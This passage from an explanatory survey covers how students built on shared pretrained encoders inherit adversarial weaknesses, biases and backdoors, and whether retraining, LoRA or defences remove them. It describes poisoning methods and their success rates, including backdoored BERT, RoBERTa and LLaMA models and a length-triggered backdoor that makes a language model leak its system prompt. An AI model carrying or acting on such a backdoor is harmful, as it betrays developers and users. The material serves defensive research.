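where γ is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, ‖Δθ‖ is the overall size of the change to the weights, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights do. If rounding is fine enough to make the right-hand side smaller than γ, no quantization attack can change that answer. The theorem applies to a student as much as to any other network, but the condition is hard to meet. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If rounding moved each of them by 0.005, ‖Δθ‖ would be about 16.6, so the student would need either very large leads or scores that barely respond to changes in the weights. Evans and Tanner also show that quantization is not the only kind of compression that can activate a hidden backdoor. Replacing a layer's weight matrix with a simpler approximation of lower rank can do so too.

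## What other weaknesses does a student gain by relying on its teacher's features?

Copied layers can make a student easier to attack even if nobody has tampered with them. Many teachers are public, so an attacker can download and study the same frozen layers the student uses. The student may also inherit odd associations that the teacher learned from its training data.

### Giving one picture the features of another

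An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Making one normally requires the model itself or many queries to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, needed only the teacher. They took a source picture x_s and a target picture x_t from another class, and searched for an altered picture x′ that minimises

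D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)), subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

Here T_K is the output of layer K, ideally the last frozen layer, and D is the distance between two lists of features. The function d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and P is the largest difference the attacker allows. If the features matched exactly, the equal-features argument would apply as it does to a backdoor, even though the attacker has changed the picture rather than the teacher.

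The table shows how often this worked on four students. In the last column, any wrong answer counted as a success, and the attacker could pick the easiest of five target pictures.

| Student's task | Frozen layers | Given the target's class | Given any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
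| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked best on the students with the most frozen layers, but the tasks, teachers and values of P also differed, so freezing may not explain the whole pattern. The 100% result for irises is weak evidence, because that student was very sensitive to any noise. Deleting 2% of the pixels at random cut its accuracy from 88% to 52%.

The attack's success depended heavily on which layer the attacker matched. On the face student, it was at least 88.4% at layer 13 or later, but only 1.2% at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture. An ordinary adversarial attack on the teacher's own classes fooled the students less than 0.3% of the time, because it pushes pictures across the decision boundaries of the teacher's old head, which the students don't have.

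### Finding out which teacher a student uses

The attacker has to know which teacher the builder chose. Wang and colleagues found a way to work this out from a student's class scores. If only the last layer is new, the scores are

S(x) = W T(x) + b

where T(x) are the teacher's features and W and b are the new layer's weights and biases. For each candidate teacher, the attacker computes a picture whose features are all close to zero. If the student uses that teacher, the first term almost vanishes and only b remains. The biases turned out to be nearly equal, so the student gave every class about the same score.

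The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the scores are equal and close to 1 when one class dominates. They tested seven students, each built on a different teacher. The coefficient was at most 0.058 with the right teacher's pictures and at least 0.443 with any other teacher's. The method could even distinguish two releases of the same Google model. It fails when the builder has retrained more than the last layer, but the attacker can infer from that failure that the student will be harder to fool.

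Wang and colleagues then built students by following the tutorials of three machine-learning platforms. When only the last layer was retrained, the attack produced the chosen class 96.5% of the time for Google's tutorial, 99.4% for Microsoft's and 88.0% for PyTorch's. The PyTorch student only had to tell ants from bees, so any mistake counted as a success for the attack. Retraining every layer of that student lowered the rate only to 87.4%. They think the training was too short and too gentle to change the copied weights much.

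One defence was to retrain all the layers of the face student while requiring its features to differ from the teacher's. This cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen class from 92.6% to 30.9%, while the student's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. Attacks meant to cause any wrong answer still succeeded 91.5% of the time.

### Students that retrain every layer

The flower result suggests that full fine-tuning protects a student, but this may not hold for other tasks. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested full fine-tuning on five tasks, using an attack that Rezaei and Liu introduced in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. This attack doesn't use a target picture. It alters the input so that one of the teacher's features becomes extremely large while the others stay near zero, and it succeeds if the student then misclassifies the input.

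The table gives the induced-error rate for the altered pictures. All the students are ResNet-18 networks, and the teacher learned from ImageNet.

| How the builder trained the student | Dogs | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 96.06% | 96.47% | 92.49% | 88.95% | 86.40% |
| Every layer, from the teacher's weights | 89.36% | 50.33% | 73.75% | 54.75% | 14.07% |
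| Every layer, from random weights | 5.99% | 6.14% | 5.82% | 6.73% | 3.00% |
| Renofeation | 9.83% | 3.41% | 7.16% | 11.08% | 2.86% |

Full fine-tuning helped most on flowers and least on dogs. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, so the teacher's features already suited them and needed little change. Across all the tasks and several training methods, students whose weights or features were closer to the teacher's were easier to fool.

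The third row is an essential control because the alterations were large. Each pixel could change by up to 40% of its full range, which a person could easily notice. Students trained from random weights withstood the same pictures, so the damage to the other students came from what they shared with the teacher. However, those trained from random weights were much less accurate, scoring 51.9% on human actions, compared with 77.2% for full fine-tuning.

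Chin and colleagues propose a remedy, Renofeation, that is meant to provide both benefits. The student starts from random weights and learns to imitate the teacher's features on the new task's pictures. To keep the imitation imprecise, the method randomly drops some features during training and averages the weights from many points in the run. Accuracy was about the same as or better than with ordinary fine-tuning on every task except dogs, where it was 3.7 points lower. Without the two sources of imprecision, the induced-error rate ranged from 7.3% to 60.8%, even though the student had copied no weights, so a student seems to gain the weakness just by imitating the teacher's features closely enough.

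### Attacks on widely shared encoders

Recent systems often share a few large encoders, so one attacker's work can threaten many systems. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images, each with a frozen public encoder and a small trained head. The attacker knew the encoder but nothing about the head, and trained a substitute head on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. The attacker could change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range.

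| What the attacker used | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| The encoder and a substitute head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| The encoder alone | 50% | 51% | 28% |

These are again induced-error rates. Keeping the head secret gave almost no protection against an attacker who could train a substitute. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since attacks using the encoder alone were only about half as effective. In this comparison the attacker also trained on the same pictures as the detector's builder, although Musso and colleagues also report high success rates with different training data. DINOv2 resisted attacks better than the other encoders even when the attacker had the whole detector, so the choice of encoder affects how vulnerable a detector is.

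An attacker may not need to know the student's task. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 40% without using any information about the student's classes. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) uses one method aimed at the encoder to disrupt classification, captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation.

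Builders can't always fix a shared encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen image encoder. Training that encoder to be more robust would require retraining the entire model, because the other parts depend on its features. The paper instead tests dithering, which redraws each picture with fewer shades.

### Fences, tennis balls and faces

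A student can also inherit mistakes that no attacker caused. Salman and colleagues looked for patterns that ordinary ImageNet models associate with particular classes. Besides the link between yellow circles and tennis balls, they found that laying a chain-like pattern over any picture made the models more likely to answer "chainlink fence". They then laid these patterns over test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has neither class.

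The predictions of students built on an ImageNet teacher shifted strongly towards particular CIFAR-10 classes when the pattern was present, whether the builder had retrained only the last layer or all of them. The predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights stayed spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The fence pattern had similar effects in students that classified birds, flowers, food and scenes. Somebody who knows how a popular teacher responds to such a pattern could use it much like a trigger, without modifying the teacher.

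The comparison with networks trained from scratch shows that the sensitivity came from the teacher, but it does not show that pictures of fences caused it, because the teacher also learned from the rest of ImageNet. A teacher trained on ImageNet without the fence class would have been a better control.

The researchers' test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has a control of that kind. They trained two teachers to sort faces into young and old, each on 10,000 pictures:

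| Teacher | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

They then trained students for the same task on 10,000 other faces, half young and half old. In one version all the faces were of women, in another 80% were, and in the third, 50% were. In all three, students of the skewed teacher depended more on gender than students of the balanced one. The skewed teacher's students were still more inclined to call men old and women young.

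The students trained only on women saw no pictures of men, so they couldn't learn that gender was no guide to age. The result with equal numbers is more surprising, since gender didn't predict age in those pictures. A likely explanation is that the skewed teacher's features mix age and gender, so that a feature useful for recognising old faces also responds to men. A new head can't use the age part of such a feature without the gender part. Salman and colleagues give these results as charts. Their students had the same task as the teacher, so the test is better evidence about balancing the new data than about changing the task.

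A smaller experiment with cats and dogs had a similar result. The teacher was trained on pictures that showed people with dogs but never with cats. Its student was trained only on pictures without people, but was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present.

### Poisoning the head on a clean encoder

A clean teacher doesn't protect a student if somebody tampers with the rest of the student's training. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) studies federated transfer learning, in which a server trains an encoder on public data and freezes it, and the participants, such as hospitals, train only a shared head. In the main test, one of ten participants added a trigger to 1% of its pictures and changed their labels to the target class.

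| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed patterns | 1.0–2.6% | 1.7–4.8% | 1.2–1.4% | 0.5–4.7% |
| A trained pattern (A3FL) | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Features of the target class | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% |

The figures are shares of triggered pictures on which the backdoor worked. Fixed patterns almost always failed. Arazzi and colleagues explain that the frozen layers respond mainly to features they learned during their own training, and the attacker can't teach them to recognise a new pattern. The tiny amount of altered data must also have made the attack harder. But even when the attacker altered 30% of the pictures, a computed patch in the corner worked only 7.8–32.3% of the time, which supports the explanation based on frozen layers.

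Their own attack works with the frozen layers. The attacker computes a trigger that contains features of the target class and places it over the part of the picture that the model relies on most. For example, the attacker might cover a horse with a pattern that the encoder recognises as a ship. A variant that blends the trigger into the picture was less visible and about as effective.

It isn't clear how much of this success required a malicious participant. A trigger that replaces a picture's main features with those of the target class might also fool an unpoisoned head, and the main comparison gives no success rate for that case. When the attacker left halfway through training, the success rate fell by only about 5%. That could mean the backdoor lasts well, or that the trigger never depended much on the poisoning. In either case, the clean encoder stopped crude triggers but not one designed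 around its features.

### A teacher that reveals the student's training data

A compromised teacher can also harm the student's builder without making the student give wrong answers. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023), Tian, Suya and colleagues altered teachers so that a finished student reveals whether its private training data included a certain person or group. For example, if the student learned from the faces of patients with one disease, an attacker could find out whether a particular person was among them.

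As in the three-feature example, training doesn't change the student's weights on a feature that is zero in every training picture. The attacker trains the teacher so that a few chosen features are zero for ordinary pictures and large for pictures of the chosen person. The student's weights on those features then change only if the builder's data include that person, and even a few pictures change them noticeably. An attacker who obtains the student can tell from those weights whether the person was in the data, and one who can only query the student can infer it from the scores.

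The results below are for students trained on 10,000 pictures, ten of which showed the person or group in question. The AUC is the probability that the attacker's test gives a higher score to a random student trained with such pictures than to one trained without them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Student's task | What the attacker wants to detect | AUC, normal teacher | AUC, altered teacher |
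|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | One person | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Smiling | One person | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Age | One person | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Smiling | Older people | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Age | Asian people | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The alteration lowered accuracy by less than 0.9 points. Attackers who could only query the student needed more examples, and reached an AUC above 0.9 when at least 50 of the 10,000 pictures showed the person or group.

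This simple version is easy to detect, because a builder can run ordinary pictures through the teacher and notice features that are always zero. Tian and colleagues therefore made a stealthier version, in which the chosen features are active for all pictures but stronger for the chosen group. Standard methods for finding unusual examples flagged fewer than 10% of the relevant pictures in almost every test. But the stealthier attack was also weaker. With at least 100 relevant pictures, its AUC for detecting older people in the smile data was above 0.78, compared with a perfect score for the simple version.

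### Inherited robustness

Reusing features can also make a student safer. Adversarial training, which means including adversarial examples in a network's training, can make the network more resistant to them. It is slow and needs a lot of data, so a builder with a small dataset would benefit from inheriting that resistance. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) froze the layers of adversarially trained teachers and trained new last layers on ordinary pictures.

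| Teacher's data → student's data | Teacher's training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 68.88% | 15.21% |

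This test was demanding because the attacker had access to the complete student, not only its teacher. Students of ordinary teachers got almost everything wrong. Students of robust teachers kept some accuracy, even though they had not been trained on adversarial examples. The protection was only partial, since a network of the same kind that was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself scored 53.11% under attack, more than twice the student's score. When there were only a few images per class, the student of a robust teacher had the best combination of clean accuracy and robustness.

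The loss in clean accuracy ranged from 2 to 11 points. Shafahi and colleagues recovered much of it by training all the layers, with a penalty for moving the student's features away from the teacher's. For CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, one setting raised clean accuracy from 72.05% to 79.35% and left accuracy under attack at 17.61%. With a very weak penalty, clean accuracy reached 89.07% but almost all the robustness disappeared. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence, intended to avoid the trade-off altogether, that the student's builder can apply to a downloaded encoder.

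Robust encoders can protect vision-language models too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares versions of LLaVA-1.5 that differ only in their image encoder. Adversarial pictures computed on the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded 35.0% of the time against the version that used it, but at most 0.6% of the time against versions with three hardened encoders. But pictures computed on one hardened encoder worked better against the other hardened versions than pictures computed on the ordinary encoder did. Switching to a hardened encoder therefore helps most while attackers still compute their pictures on the ordinary one.

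## How many layers must be retrained to remove a hidden behaviour?

A builder who distrusts a teacher's frozen layers can unfreeze and retrain some of them. This works well against latent backdoors if the retraining includes early enough layers. Retraining every layer on clean data weakens other backdoors but doesn't remove them, and some backdoors designed to withstand this survive almost intact.

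### Past the planted layer

Yao and colleagues planted a latent backdoor at layer 14 of their 16-layer face network, then varied how many layers the student's builder froze. The attack worked on every triggered picture when the first 14 or 15 layers were frozen, but its success rate fell to 0% once training changed any layer before the 14th.

The attack probably fails so completely because it needs triggered pictures to match the target class closely at layer 14. If an earlier layer changes, layer 14 receives different inputs and the match is lost. Training on clean photographs can change how the early layers respond to the trigger, a coloured square in the corner, because ordinary photographs have pixels there too. The behaviour may therefore be less persistent than the span argument might suggest, since that argument covers only directions that clean training leaves unused.

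Removing a hidden behaviour takes more retraining than the number of layers suggests, because layers differ greatly in size. The last two layers of this network hold about 17 million weights, while layer 14 alone holds about 103 million, roughly three-quarters of the total. A builder who retrains four layers instead of two is therefore retraining most of the network's weights.

Retraining more layers can reduce accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that the face student became less accurate as they trained more layers on the same pictures. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a large network fits the peculiarities of a small dataset. Accuracy does not always fall immediately. For irises, training the last two layers of a clean teacher instead of only the last one raised accuracy from 90.4% to 94.4%, but retraining two layers did not remove a backdoor at layer 14.

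The builder doesn't know which layer the attacker chose. Yao and colleagues suggest running the attack on the downloaded teacher to find the earliest layer where it works, then retraining the layers after that one. But by their own lemma, a backdoor planted at that layer survives if the layer stays frozen, so the builder has to retrain it too, and preferably some layers before it. A better-equipped attacker might still make the attack work at an earlier layer than the builder could.

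### Every layer, with and without the trigger

Full fine-tuning, which lets every layer change, does not always remove a backdoor. Salman and colleagues tested it by training students on clean pictures. Across the new tasks, students of the altered teacher still made more errors with the yellow square than students of a clean teacher did, but the gap was smaller than with frozen layers.

Adding the square at random to the student's training pictures only partly helped with frozen layers, but it removed the extra errors once every layer could change. This suggests that to remove the behaviour, the layers that respond to the trigger must be free to change, and the training data must include examples in which that response causes errors. Clean pictures provide no such examples, so if training on them weakens the behaviour, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

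Full fine-tuning also did not remove associations learned from ordinary pictures. The cat-and-dog student still associated people with dogs, and the student trained only on women's faces still associated gender with age.

### Small corrections beside the old weights

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the teacher's stored weights unchanged, and it was unclear whether it would disturb a backdoor. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on language models. They planted backdoors using long film reviews from one collection, then trained the models on clean sentences from another. In both cases, the task was to classify a text as positive or negative. The trigger was either the rare word "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie".

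| Model and trigger | Attack success after full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% |

Some of these rates are far below 50% in a two-class task, so the tests must have left out texts that already belonged to the target class. Judging by the models' clean accuracy, a model without a backdoor would misclassify around 5–8% of the remaining texts. Full fine-tuning therefore came close to removing the sentence backdoor from RoBERTa and LLaMA, but it left most of BERT's backdoor in place.

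LoRA removed almost none of the hidden behaviour. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few numbers that the model receives along with the text, also removed almost none. The number of trained parameters seems to matter. On RoBERTa, one version of prompt tuning left an average attack success rate of 90.4%, while a version with more trainable parameters left 58.8%. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was narrower when the trigger was a type of sentence structure instead of particular words, with attack success rates of 71–79% after LoRA and 47–68% after full fine-tuning.

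Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests with an attacker who had the builder's own training data. The attack success rate after full fine-tuning rose in eight of nine comparisons. The largest rise was for the sentence trigger on LLaMA, from 14.2% to 99.7%. The rate fell only for the rare-word trigger on BERT, to 45.8%.

A likely reason for the general rise is that the size of each training step depends on the model's error. If the attacker has already trained the model on the builder's data, the model makes few errors on that data, so fine-tuning changes the weights very little, even when the builder retrains every layer.

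These students all performed the same task as the compromised model, so the results are better evidence about adapting a model to new data than about reusing it for an unrelated task.

### A backdoor in the first layer

Latent backdoors failed in early layers because those layers had too many features for Yao and colleagues to train to match. In *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by rewriting the first layer without any training.

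The first layer of most image networks skips some positions in the picture, for example by applying its filters at every second pixel or to separate blocks of pixels. When a signal is sampled too sparsely, two different signals can look the same. This effect, called aliasing, is why a car wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards.

The attack rewrites the filters so that their output depends more on some pixels than on their neighbours. This changes the output little for ordinary photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar. But somebody who knows which pixels have more influence can alter those pixels in one picture so that it produces nearly the same first-layer output as another. The equal-features argument then applies from the first layer onwards, however the builder trains the later layers.

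Only a change to the first layer can break the match, and fine-tuning seems to change that layer very little. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because the gradients there are small and the altered filters cause few errors for training to correct. The table shows how often the attack worked on students of two image networks, with 100 altered pictures for each task.

| Student's task | ResNet-50, last layer trained | ResNet-50, every layer trained | ViT-S, last layer trained | ViT-S, every layer trained |
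|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 77% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Flowers | 83% | 70% | 95% | 97% |
| 101 kinds of object | 78% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| 256 kinds of object | 79% | 88% | 86% | 91% |

Full fine-tuning gave no consistent protection. In a separate test on a ResNet-18 trained for CIFAR-10, the aliasing attack worked 98.9% of the time after every layer was fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 23.5% and that of a latent backdoor to 24.3%. Chance could account for part of those two figures because the task has only ten classes.

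The attacker can alter the teacher without knowing the student's task, and altering ResNet-18 took 14 seconds. The attack takes more work later, because no fixed sticker works on every input. The attacker has to compute a separate change for each picture, using a photograph of the class they want the student to predict, and then feed the changed picture to the student.

This makes the attack partly an adversarial example. Wei and colleagues measured that part by running the same calculation against an unaltered ResNet-18. It worked 31.9% of the time, so the rewritten filters accounted for about two-thirds of the success. The alterations to the pictures were also clearly visible. For ResNet-50, students of clean teachers recognised the original subject in only 65–77% of the altered pictures.

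The same experiments also compared full fine-tuning with last-layer retraining when the teacher was clean. With ResNet-50, training every layer made students 1.0 to 2.9 points less accurate on three of the four tasks and slightly more accurate on the fourth. With ViT-S, full fine-tuning matched or improved the accuracy of last-layer retraining on all four, so the loss that Yao and colleagues saw is not inevitable.

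Retraining worked better after the weights had been deliberately damaged. Wei and colleagues smoothed the weights of a compromised ViT-S and then trained every layer to recognise pet breeds. With fairly strong smoothing, attack success fell to 12%, or to 31% if the attacker knew about the smoothing and allowed for it. Accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 93.4% without smoothing. When they trained only the last layer after the same smoothing, accuracy dropped to 71.9%, so smoothing is of little use to a builder who lacks the resources to fine-tune every layer.

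### Backdoors prepared for full fine-tuning

An attacker can also prepare for a builder who trains every layer. In a finetuning-activated attack, the published encoder shows no backdoor until the builder's clean training activates it. FAB, a 2025 method originally designed for language models, does this by optimising the weights so that fine-tuning will produce the backdoor. The older Hibernated Backdoor method aligns the changes made by clean training with those that would strengthen the backdoor.

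Poison-then-Hide, the attack by Jin and colleagues, has three stages. The attackers first fine-tune several copies of a clean encoder on pictures like those the builder might use. They then compute a trigger, a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, that leads these simulated students to the target class but does not affect the original model. Next, they train the encoder on both clean and triggered pictures, so that it learns the expected task and the backdoor together. Finally, they train it further to suppress the target class whenever the trigger is present, while keeping the encoder close to its original state.

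The attackers have to anticipate both the student's kind of task and a class it will have. The main test of a change in data used two collections of aerial photographs. The attackers prepared the attack with RESISC, and the builder fine-tuned every layer on UC Merced. Both collections include the target class, car parks. The table gives flip rates, the strictest measure of success.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | CLIP | DINOv2 |
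|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.5% | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| FAB | 17.9% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.3% | 0.02% | 3.4% |
| Latent backdoor | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The last row agrees with the layer test by Yao and colleagues, since no layers were frozen here. The comparison with FAB is less fair, because Jin and colleagues had to adapt it from language models to images. In another of their tests, their version of FAB was active in 97% of cases before fine-tuning, when such an attack should be inactive.

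Poison-then-Hide also had a smaller lead on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the builder's training data. With ResNet-50, its flip rate was 71.8%, compared with 63.3% for Hibernated Backdoor and 58.3% for FAB, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In a task with only two classes, the older attacks also survived full fine-tuning.

Poison-then-Hide worked about as well against LoRA as against full fine-tuning. In a single run on photographs of house numbers, the student assigned 55.0% of triggered pictures to the target class after LoRA, compared with an average of 54.1% after full fine-tuning. If an attacker has prepared for every layer to change, a builder loses little protection by changing fewer parameters.

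### Why the backdoor survives

Jin and colleagues think the backdoor lasts because the encoder learns it together with the honest task. If both depend on the same features, clean fine-tuning strengthens the ones the backdoor needs. They compared saved versions of the compromised encoder that responded about equally to the trigger but differed in how well they had learned the honest task. Versions with higher clean accuracy tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54).

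The small-gradient explanation would also fit this result, and the two explanations are compatible. An encoder that already does the task well produces fewer errors, so fine-tuning changes it less. But learning the honest task is not enough to preserve the backdoor. Encoders with Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on the aerial photographs during the attack, yet the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning stayed below 20%.

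Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the trigger. When Jin and colleagues replaced their trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or a trigger computed as for a latent backdoor, the encoder could still learn the backdoor, but fine-tuning largely erased it. They also prove that a student will inherit the attack if its training stays close enough to that of a simulated student, but acknowledge that the proof doesn't explain how clean fine-tuning reactivates a backdoor that the last stage has suppressed.

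The suppression may not matter much. Leaving out the term that hides the backdoor lowered the final success rate on house numbers only from 59% to 52%. The evidence that the backdoor is dormant before fine-tuning is also weaker than it looks. The published ResNet-50 assigned only 0.01% of triggered aerial photographs to the target class, but it classified just 2.1% of clean ones correctly, which is about the accuracy of guessing among 45 classes.

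More importantly, the trigger might fool students even without a backdoor, because Jin and colleagues compute it on students of an unaltered encoder. The main comparisons don't include such students as a control, so they can't show how much of the 87.5% comes from the altered weights.

### Removing the backdoor and fine-tuning again

Jin and colleagues tried several defences on ResNet-50 students that classified RESISC photographs. Without a defence, these students assigned 87.1% of triggered pictures to the target class. Fine-pruning removes the channels that respond least to clean pictures, because a backdoor may be using them. MIMIC trains the compromised network to imitate a reference encoder, which can be a clean encoder or a pruned copy of the compromised network.

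| Defence applied to the finished student | Clean accuracy after the defence | Attack success after the defence | Attack success after more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 61.7% | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | not reported | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | not reported | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Fine-pruning reduced the student's accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%, so a builder would naturally fine-tune it again on clean data. Doing so restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor. Someone who tested the student straight after fine-pruning would therefore have underestimated the backdoor in the final model, even if they had the trigger.

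Applying the defences to the encoder before the builder's fine-tuning did not work reliably either. After pruning and then fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time. After MIMIC, it succeeded 19.9% of the time with a clean reference and 47.5% with a pruned one. The clean-reference result is also relevant to the missing control, because the same trigger was much less effective in the student once the encoder had learned to imitate a clean one. This suggests that the altered weights contributed a large part of the original success.

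MARTINI reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to resist it, but the attack still had an 81.5% success rate after more fine-tuning. DeDe, which tries to reject suspicious inputs, rejected 79–89% of clean pictures. Neural Cleanse and DECREE, which search a model for signs of a backdoor, found none in the five published encoders. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five finished students but did not include the real target among its most suspicious classes.

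CLIP-Inspector was much more successful. It flagged all five compromised CLIP models and reduced attack success to 2.2%, about the rate expected by chance, while keeping clean accuracy at 95.1%. It works only on CLIP, and Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to fully fine-tuned models. But its result shows that a backdoor can survive the builder's training and still be removed.

### A language model trained for another job

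Language models can also keep a hidden behaviour because further training usually leaves them with the same output layer. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Once the input is long enough, the model reveals its system prompt, the developer's private instructions. In tests with realistic prompts, the model leaked the correct system prompt every time for inputs of 67 or 68 tokens (words or parts of words), just above the chosen threshold of 64.

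The model had learned this behaviour along with programming tasks. Wen and colleagues then trained it to sort news stories by topic, a task unrelated to programming or system prompts. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a clean model trained the same way, so the usual accuracy check would have missed the attack.

This result is notable because some of the news stories were probably long enough to meet the trigger condition. If so, the clean training paired the trigger with a harmless answer in some examples, the kind of data that helped Salman and colleagues remove the effect of their yellow square. But the news examples may not have contained a system prompt, in which case the model had nothing to leak.

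Such counterexamples can weaken this kind of backdoor, though not always by much. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues mixed them into the data used to plant one in a news classifier. When the trigger was one exact length, increasing the number of counterexamples from 20 to 100 lowered attack success from 96.9% to 78.1%. When the trigger was any length above a minimum, success fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%.

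The 40% figure comes from one kind of behaviour and one new task. It also doesn't cover the case where a builder replaces the output layer with a classification head. A student with such a head could not write out a system prompt, but its features might still respond to the length of the input.

### Similar tasks, more data and better preparation

Whether an attack that relies on frozen layers survives depends on how far back the builder retrains. Retraining from an early enough layer removes a latent backdoor, but the aliasing attack sits in a layer that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. For attacks designed for full fine-tuning, how closely the student's task matches what the attacker expected matters more than how far back the builder retrains.

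Jin and colleagues tested this with digits. They prepared Poison-then-Hide on photographs of house numbers, and students trained on such photographs had a flip rate of 45.2%. When they fine-tuned the same compromised encoders on handwritten digits, the students were 99.4% accurate, but the flip rate fell to 0.04%. Having the same ten classes was not enough for the attack to work when the pictures looked very different. The two collections of aerial photographs also differed, but the attack still worked because the difference was smaller.

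More clean data alone did not remove the backdoor. In one test, the attackers had 3,000 photographs of house numbers, while the builder fine-tuned on about 200 times as many. The student still assigned 55.3% of triggered pictures to the target class, when about 10% would be normal. Giving the attackers 73,000 photographs did not increase the rate.

The content of the data can matter more than the amount. In a test on aerial photographs, Jin and colleagues gave the builder clean, correctly labelled versions of some of the 919 pictures that the attackers had altered. The flip rate was 99.6% with none of these clean pictures and averaged 45.8% with a quarter of them, though it varied enormously between runs. It fell to 6.4% with three-quarters and to zero with all of them. A builder could hardly arrange this on purpose without knowing which pictures the attackers had used. It also may not always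 work, since the builder's house-number data seem to have included the attackers' pictures and the backdoor survived there.

Finally, the attacker's preparation affects how much retraining a backdoor can withstand. The quantization faults that Hong and colleagues planted in image networks disappeared after full fine-tuning, but their attack was not designed to survive further training. Poison-then-Hide prepares for further training by simulating student models, and it works better when those students are realistic. With only one simulated student, the attack on house numbers was unreliable, and using more than about five helped little. Five students trained for only 250 steps gave a success rate of 25.8%, compared with 50.8% for a more varied and better-trained set. An attacker who can readily imitate the builder's training can therefore plan for full fine-tuning, and published recipes for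 fine-tuning popular encoders make that imitation easier.

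## Does a student trained on the teacher's outputs inherit the same behaviours?

A builder who fine-tunes every layer still starts from the teacher's weights. In knowledge distillation, the student instead learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, so distillation can help show how much the copied weights matter. Ordinary backdoors mostly disappear when the builder distils on clean data. In the exceptions, the distillation inputs make the teacher's outputs reveal something about the backdoor.

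### Learning from the teacher's scores

The builder runs a set of inputs through the teacher and trains the student, often a smaller network, to give similar outputs. For a classifier, the builder usually turns the teacher's scores into softened probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the score for class i and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a photograph scores 8 for dog, 4 for wolf and 0 for truck. With τ = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. With τ = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student learns more about which classes the teacher finds similar. Training then minimises

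L = (1 − α) ℓ(student(x), y) + α τ² D(teacher(x), student(x))

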